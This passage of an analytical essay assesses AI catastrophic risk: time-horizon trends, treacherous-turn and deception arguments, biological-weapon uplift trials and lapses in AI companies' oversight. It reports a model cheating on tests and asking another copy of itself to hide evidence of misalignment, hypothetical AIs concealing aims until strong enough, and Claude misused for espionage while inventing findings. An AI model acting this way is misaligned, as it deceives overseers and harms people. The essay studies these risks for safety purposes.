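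If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 500-fold since ChaosGPT. Even people close to the work did not expect such fast growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

As a rough approximation, suppose a model is equally likely to fail, beyond repair, in every minute of human-equivalent work. Its chance of success then halves with each horizon's worth of work. With a five-minute horizon, it finishes an hour-long task about once in 4,000 attempts and a month-long one essentially never. With a 40-hour horizon, it finishes a 160-hour task, about a month's work, 6% of the time. A plan of that length would probably fail if it allowed only one attempt, but could well succeed if it allowed many. Actual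 failures are less evenly spread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third. If a plan contained even one task of the kind a model always fails, it would fail however often the model retried, much as Aum's biological work failed despite repeated attempts.

The figures in the table are also less exact than they look. METR changed its tasks along the way, and has few long tasks with measured human times. Cotra notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions barely changed the doubling time but changed the horizons themselves a good deal. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation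 and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth after GPT-4 therefore came easily, and the more recent growth is more impressive.

A more serious doubt is that the measure may not cover the right sort of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, unlike a plan to seize power. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. According to Newsroom America's *METR's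 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Strategic competence depends on this kind of judgement, so it has probably grown more slowly than the table suggests, but it has still grown. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

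### Behaving well while weak

ChaosGPT posted its aims publicly. If every weak model with a dangerous goal did that, people would have plenty of warning before a strong one acted, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued nine years earlier that they might get no warning.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines decades in which AI gradually improves. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and each time the fix is a smarter system that makes fewer mistakes. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system, test it in isolation, find that it becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, and release it. The release is a disaster because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", a reversal Bostrom calls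 the treacherous turn.

LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives the usual explanation, which is strategic. While a system is weak, its operators can shut it down or change its goals, so a system whose goals conflict with theirs has a reason to seem friendly. Once it can resist them, that reason disappears, even though its goals haven't changed. To behave this way, the system must understand that it is weak, that people are watching it, and that certain actions would alarm them.

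Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly and gives two other ways it could happen. A system might not care about its own survival if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It could then malfunction in a way that taught them a false lesson, so that they trusted the successor more. Alternatively, a system might be sincere until it discovered a new way to achieve its goal. Suppose it spends years making its sponsor happy by being useful and charming, then becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It might hide this idea until it was strong enough to get away with it.

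### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks faking good values would be harder than having them. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that an AI with little computing power to spare will very likely adopt human values if people consistently teach it those values, through their interactions with it, as it grows from below human intelligence to human level. A journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, calls this claim the Value Learning Thesis. Human values are a dense network of judgements, and a system that only pretended to hold them would have to work out what a sincere one would do while also keeping track of its own aims. Goertzel compares this to the difficulty of maintaining a web of lies, and to the way people who live in a foreign culture often come to share its outlook.

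According to LessWrong, people sometimes call Goertzel's scenario the "sordid stumble". The name suggests a slightly different claim, that a system with bad aims would blunder and reveal them before it learned to hide them. One can believe this without accepting Goertzel's thesis that a well-taught system would probably not have bad aims.

Goertzel's own argument looks weaker now than it did in 2016. A model has to fake human values only where somebody is checking. It also learns what a decent person would do from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be able to imitate one easily. Goertzel also set aside the dangers of systems trained purely by reward, because he expected such systems to be too inefficient to matter. Today's models are trained only partly by reward, but Newsroom America credits reward-based training with much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics.

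There is better evidence that an AI will try to hide its aims before it is able to. ChaosGPT planned to conceal its aims and then tweeted them. This is weak evidence, because a person had assigned its goal and it was designed to display its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June 2026, provides stronger evidence. Nobody had told this model to misbehave, yet METR detected more cheating from it than from any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. It cheated so often that METR could not settle on an estimate of its time horizon, which was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

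METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if the company could catch cheating and clumsy cover-ups, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This roughly matches the stumble prediction, although cheating on a test is a much smaller aim than taking over.

A stumble can protect people only if models with bad aims hide them badly for long enough that people can respond. Faster progress shortens that period. Suppose bad aims first become visible at one time horizon, and models can reliably hide them once the horizon is eight times longer, which takes three doublings. People would have 21 months to respond if the time horizon doubled every seven months, but less than 11 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Nobody knows whether the real gap is eightfold, or whether the ability to hide bad aims rises with the time horizon at all.

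People also have to act on what they see. Most of those who watched ChaosGPT laughed, reasonably, and Vice concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear". The Japanese police had far stronger evidence against Aum Shinrikyo and still did little. Acting in the wrong way might be worse than doing nothing. If a company trains a model until its visible misbehaviour disappears, it may have removed the bad aims or taught the model to hide them. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions.

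Some dangers would not be preceded by a failed attempt that warned people, even if everyone was alert. Bostrom's sincere system has no harmful plan to reveal until it discovers that it can make its sponsor happy with brain electrodes, and by then it may be good at keeping secrets. Misuse can also come without warning, even if the model is never deceptive, because a person who wants to kill many people and understands that today's model is too weak to help can wait for a better one.

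### Whether good behaviour is evidence

The philosopher John Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, objects that the treacherous turn argument proves too much. He compares Bostrom with sceptical theists, who defend belief in God against the argument from evil. They say that humans cannot expect to understand God's reasons, so the fact that some suffering seems pointless is no evidence that it is. Critics reply that anyone who accepts this can no longer trust ordinary judgements about what is good or bad. On Danaher's reading, Bostrom similarly argues that an AI that behaves well may be safe or may be deceiving people for reasons they cannot detect, so its good behaviour is no evidence of safety. Danaher thinks this could be a reason to reject the argument as absurd or an additional reason to stop building such systems, and he wants people in this debate to be clearer about whether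 they are discussing what is possible or what is probable. Goertzel similarly complained, in his review of Bostrom's book, also called *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), that arguments showing only that a terrible outcome is possible often get treated as showing that it is likely.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks good behaviour can never be evidence, but the treacherous turn does not require that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of having dangerous aims, that a safe model always passes a test, and that a dangerous one passes with probability *h*. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

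0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.8).

If dangerous models pass a safety test only a tenth of the time, a pass cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. If they pass nine times in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. If they always pass, it stays at 20%, and good behaviour is no evidence of safety. How strong the evidence is depends on the model's covert capability, which varies between models and which people can try to measure. Good behaviour from ChaosGPT would have been quite strong evidence of safety, because it could not keep its intentions secret even in its tweets.

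METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour reassuring because cheating that people catch is good evidence that OpenAI can detect problems, even though it reflects badly on the model. METR also said that much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried. Together, these judgements might seem to invite Danaher's complaint, as though no behaviour could settle the matter, but the first is about OpenAI's ability to detect problems, not the model's aims. A future model that hardly ever misbehaved might have better aims or better concealment, and its behaviour alone would not show which. METR says that to find out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release testing does not give them.

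## Tests of AI help with biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme seems to have failed mainly because its members lacked the right skills. Researchers can test whether an AI model would supply such skills by giving people a task that resembles part of the work but doesn't produce a weapon. They then compare the results of people who have a model with those of people who don't. These experiments, known as uplift trials, are among the main evidence AI companies use to judge how much a new model would help an attacker.

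### What an uplift trial measures

The organisers of a trial recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as students with little laboratory experience or biologists with doctorates who have never worked on weapons. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. One group may use an AI model and the internet, while the comparison group has only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups similar apart from their access to the model, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. If 20% of the assisted group and 10% of the comparison group succeed, the uplift is twofold.

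Most trials score written work, such as answers to questions or a plan that experts check against a list of necessary steps. The participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) worked entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks. A few trials score laboratory work instead.

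A written plan is weaker evidence of danger because the expert who marks it may miss an error that would ruin the work, and because even a correct plan does not show that its author could carry it out. But plans are much cheaper, quicker and safer to test, so most of the evidence comes from them.

Organisers usually test a version of the model without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", to measure what the model can do rather than how well the company's filters work. The results are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

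### The first tests

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published one of the earliest studies, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

A year later, Anthropic was less sure that its models were harmless. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a published account of the new models' abilities and risks, covered uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert testing and several automated tests. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The measurements that Amodei cites, of a possible doubling or tripling, date from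 about the same time.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier public studies had mostly tested planning and finding information. The few that involved hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half had studied biological subjects. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. They could try each task as often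 as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The second group had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The judges of the results did not know who had used AI.

The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among people who attended at least 35 of the sessions, the gap on that task was somewhat larger and was significant.

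So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is not very informative. By a rough calculation, even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

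The researchers chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. But it is consistent with how far people got before they failed, as the group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The interval is compatible with the doubling that Amodei mentions but hardly with a tripling, although the tasks behind his figures may have been quite different.

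The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Those with AI sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but they were often wrong on a task that required precise designs and the right materials, and a beginner was unlikely to notice the errors.

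The trial is weak evidence about the absolute chance of an attack. It tested only the skill premise, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and nobody had to hide. A real novice would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and avoid detection. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help, whereas Aum's members worked together for years. Five beginners also finished the core tasks using only the internet, which suggests that the work is very hard for a novice but not impossible.

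### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two trials with more highly trained participants, who had doctorates in biology or equivalent training but no expertise in weapons or defence against them.

In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write complete instructions for making a virus that is difficult to work with but already described in the literature. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, as an agent.

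| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But no one produced complete instructions, and the best attempt still had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable. The groups were small, and the people with Opus 4.5 outscored those with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three. A difference of about one error may therefore mean little.

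The chance of a flawless plan can rise much faster than the average number of errors falls. If each of the 18 errors were equally likely and independent, which is unrealistic, Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 errors would give it a (1 − 6.6/18)^18, or about 0.03%, chance of making none. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would give it about a 0.7% chance, more than 20 times as high. A further drop of about the same size, to Anthropic's threshold of 1.8, would raise the chance to 15%. If the same few steps defeat nearly everyone, as one step seems to have defeated Aum, the true chance at each average is lower. Even flawless instructions would leave what Anthropic calls a significant gap between protocol and execution, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

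In the other trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. Graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. But specialists testing the model could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model was a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which is different from giving ability to people who have none.

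Aum lacked a second opinion, and a model that develops its user's bad ideas in impressive detail would sometimes have failed to provide one. Developers will probably want to fix this weakness, though, because it also makes a model less useful to honest scientists.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate how much the model would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model gives specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 means its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is comparable to the rare insights of a world leader in the field. The median score was 2. Two of the biology experts gave a 3, and no one gave a 4.

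### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic compares this evidence with the two thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones.

Anthropic defined CB-2 differently when it assessed Mythos Preview. Under that definition, a model would reach the threshold by significantly helping attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage "far beyond" COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" because they made everyone more productive. It said that the threshold was meant for help more like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording, which it soon did. According to ConductAtlas, which reproduces part of the system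 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic regards the new wording as clarifying what it had always intended.

Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for an expert and not only help, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. It looks suspicious when a company rewrites a safety threshold that its models arguably meet. But Anthropic explained its reading of the threshold before changing the text, and a threshold that any useful research assistant would cross could not have guided many decisions.

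The judgements have moved as follows. The last row uses OpenAI's own scale, on which High and Critical correspond roughly to CB-1 and CB-2.

| Model | Date (2026) | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Hard to judge for CB-1, so safeguards applied; below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | CB-1; below CB-2, but much less clearly |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1; below CB-2, with some uncertainty |
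| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | CB-1; below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Below CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High |

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and as a precaution it treats its recent models as having passed. Its doubts about CB-2 have grown. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) thought that the model fell short of CB-2 but could significantly help well-resourced actors if it had no safeguards. These views are consistent only under the new definition, because a model can help significantly without replacing the expert.

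### The decision on Mythos 5.1

The case for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 rests mostly on what people noticed when working with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. The model began with optimistic plans and reassured users that practical obstacles would not matter, then readily revised the plans if someone challenged it. Reviewers found that some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more and that some figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward.

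Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Of the three chemistry experts, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

One exercise came closer to testing CB-2 directly, by comparing people who lacked the relevant specialism with people who had it. It paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which teams they were. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the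 task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap with the specialists in this exercise, although the specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed small technical problems. The exercise had only five teams, and plant disease specialists are not the few world-leading experts to whom CB-2 refers. Still, this is the most worrying result in the assessment because it suggests that a model can replace a good deal of ordinary expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, although it thought both models were below CB-2.

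Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. They were less satisfied with Anthropic's method, which depended heavily on the subjective ratings of a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. They thought such slow, labour-intensive methods might not keep up as models improve.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had given human specialists a biological design task lasting two or three hours. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had a fixed allowance of text. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and models often do better on hard problems with more resources. They wanted Anthropic to raise the allowance, show how the score changes with it,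 or justify it.

The reviewers identified two larger gaps. They knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and asked for tests aimed at the specific bottlenecks that stop an attacker. They also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had given outsiders a similar model to test for other risks. They wanted at least one independent assessor to see all the private data behind the decision and publish a conclusion.

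Anthropic strengthened its protections for Mythos 5 without finding that the model had crossed CB-2, so the real decision was made somewhere between the thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, written after the model's release, proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the main bottlenecks. This seems sensible, because a company that announced in advance what it would do if, say, critical errors fell below three would have less room to reinterpret the result afterwards.

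### The latest models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) reports only modest differences between the two models, and no improvement in several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November and did somewhat better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report to date has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of experts. The model still misjudged what was new and which technical details mattered.

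These results show speed improving much faster than judgement, since the time a model saves can almost double while its plans remain mostly unworkable. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company knows which result would have changed the decision. He expects someone to find a way around the models' weaknesses eventually, and doubts that this method of testing will predict this.

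Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Members of the public may therefore get much less help from the model than the trials found.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated it High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical. In some newer, exploratory tests, OpenAI tries to measure the scientific judgement that Anthropic's experts found lacking. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model must predict which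 hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have read the answers.

OpenAI also had its model tested by an outside group, which reviewers had wanted for Mythos 5.1. Three weeks before release, it gave several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without biological safeguards, to SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) called the model highly capable but found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. SecureBio also found that an early version rarely refused one type of dangerous request when the separate filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered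 only if the filters failed, but finding it is a good argument for outside testing.

### How much the tests show

Sceptics can point to a large gap between how well models do on written tests and how much they help in the laboratory. On a virology test with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.57, while human experts averaged 0.22. But Hong and colleagues found that novices given models that already performed strongly on biology tests completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than people without them. This fits the view that text cannot transfer hands-on knowledge. If so, the novices whom CB-1 is about remain far from being able to make a weapon, and rising test scores are weak evidence to the contrary.

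The sceptics are right that written tests are a poor way to forecast attacks if a model that outscores experts on them makes little difference to beginners in a laboratory. But the laboratory evidence is too old to show that current models are harmless. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in mid-2025 and published it on 18 February 2026. Six days later, Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally, and it has since released several stronger models. By METR's measure, which mostly covers software, the length of task that the best models can complete grew about seventeenfold between August 2025 and November 2026.

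Laboratory uplift may not have grown as fast. A better model would make fewer of the design errors that misled the novices, but it would not improve their manual skill. How much each problem contributed is perhaps the most important unknown here, and repeating the trial with current models would help to answer it. But such a trial takes eight weeks to run and about six months to publish, so its results will always cover models that people have stopped using, and companies have to decide on indirect evidence.

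Trained people also pose a threat, and they already have much of the hands-on knowledge that novices lack. The most consistent finding in the later tests is that models save them time. Anthropic said in April that it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up weapons work by people with existing expertise. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research.

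The threat from experts is harder to test. Experts can already construct credible plans for a catastrophe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a trial that scored only whether they succeed on paper would show little uplift. But a model might shorten the work, reduce the number of specialists it needs, or let a group avoid recruiting someone who might report it. A model that replaced even one such recruit would improve both the group's skill and its concealment, but an uplift trial measures only skill.

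### A model acting alone

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps a person, who supplies the intent, the physical work and some of the judgement. The misalignment version of the argument depends on what a model could do without that person. There is less evidence on this, and almost all of it is about planning.

Models plan well by human standards. When Mythos Preview wrote its virus instructions alone, its five attempts scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of biologists who had the same model's help, so the biologists added nothing measurable to the average result. Each of the five attempts also contained three to five critical errors. On the Dyno design task, also working alone, Mythos Preview's average beat at least three-quarters of the 57 specialists but not the best of them. These results suggest that a person's main contribution may soon be physical, although human experts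 could still spot errors that the model missed.

The laboratory evidence comes from simulations. According to Turner, OpenAI's system card includes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, with benign organisms as stand-ins. A simulation can show whether a model chooses sensible steps and checks its results. It is much less useful for showing whether the model can deal with contamination, faulty equipment or a procedure that fails for no obvious reason, which people solve with the help of hands-on knowledge.

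A model with a destructive aim would still need people to do the physical work, or automated equipment that people own and supervise. It might pay these people or deceive them about what they were making. But each person involved could become suspicious, so lacking a body makes concealment harder for a model as well as limiting its physical access.

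## Misuse hidden from the AI company

Unlike the participants in uplift trials, someone who wanted to build a weapon with a commercial model would have to deceive the company that runs it as well as avoid the police. Companies such as Anthropic host their models on computers they control, so they can block or record any request and close the user's account. In its public history of changes to its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four layers of protection that it planned in October 2024: limits on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing ways around the filters.

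This kind of oversight has temporarily failed at least twice. In 2025, a group of spies disguised its purpose well enough to use Claude against about 30 organisations. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the conversations of about 50,000 people.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group had got into a handful of them.

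Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided what to steal. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In a later stage, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was at most about a seventh in both stages. Claude sometimes carried out several operations a second, which no person could do.

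Claude's errors limited the campaign. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that did not work or to have discovered information that was already public. The operators had to check whatever it reported, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Biologists had a similar problem with later models, whose confident mistakes took expertise to catch.

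Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, but it lasted at least several days, because Claude kept track of its work across sessions spanning that long. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025, in which case Anthropic noticed it within about two weeks. The company says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. By then the group had stolen data from some targets, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Closing an account does not recover stolen data, so the group had stayed hidden long enough to succeed against those targets.

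Outsiders have little way to check this account. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other security teams could look for, and did not explain how it identified the group. MITRE is more cautious about who was responsible, describing a "likely China nexus". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it recommends AI for defending networks and sells a model that can do it. I trust the basic claim that spies misused Claude more than the attribution or the exact share of work, because the basic claim is embarrassing for the company.

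### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses contractors from outside firms to talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of these conversations went through the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the total at about 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. The outside firms had vetted them, but Anthropic now says many of these firms could not have screened out even the less expert attackers covered by its lower threshold, CB-1.

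The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so reviewers never saw it. Several layers of protection are much less useful if they can fail together. As an invented example, suppose each of four layers misses one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past them all. If one wrong setting disables two layers and poor vetting disables a third, only one layer still works, and one attempt in ten gets through.

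Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, explains how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip had alerted the company to a smaller problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The company may have found the larger gap while investigating this incident, but only the timing suggests this.

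To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 from neither source. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. The Next Web reports that they found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially harmful uses.

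This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence about anyone who hid their purpose. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job running such exercises, where their questions would have looked like ordinary work. If one of the 378 exercise transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had only an 8% chance of including it.

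Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges in eleven months, so short conversations do not rule out prolonged use. Zvi doubts that an attacker would need weeks of help, because someone stuck on one or two problems might get past them in a single conversation.

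In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low, without considering the contractor platforms. After the discovery, it raised that rating to low in August. It had found no victim and no plot, but it had less reason to trust its own oversight, and it wrote that there was now an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

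Zvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect many conversations. If he heard that someone had beaten the filters, he would think there was a good chance that the filters had never checked that person's traffic. This seriously limits the tests companies run on their filters, since even an excellent filter cannot catch anything in traffic it never checks.

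### Fewer accomplices

An attacker who cannot do everything alone has to recruit people, and any of them might talk, lose their nerve or go to the police. A model can take over some of their work, and a stronger model can take over more, because it completes a larger piece of work for each instruction and makes fewer mistakes that an expert would have to catch. Anthropic concluded from the espionage campaign that attackers with the right set-up could now do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers". Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warned that AI lets attackers work faster and with fewer resources. ABC7 Los Angeles' coverage, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), went further, saying that lone individuals could create attacks that would not have been possible a year earlier.

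Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plot needs ten accomplices and each has a 5% chance of exposing it in time for somebody to stop it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a model replaces eight of the ten, the chance rises to 0.95^2, or about 90%. But if the AI company hosts the model, the company may also notice the plot. If the chance that it notices in time is *d*, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.95^2 × (1 − *d*).

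| How the plotters work | Chance the plot stays secret |
|---|---|
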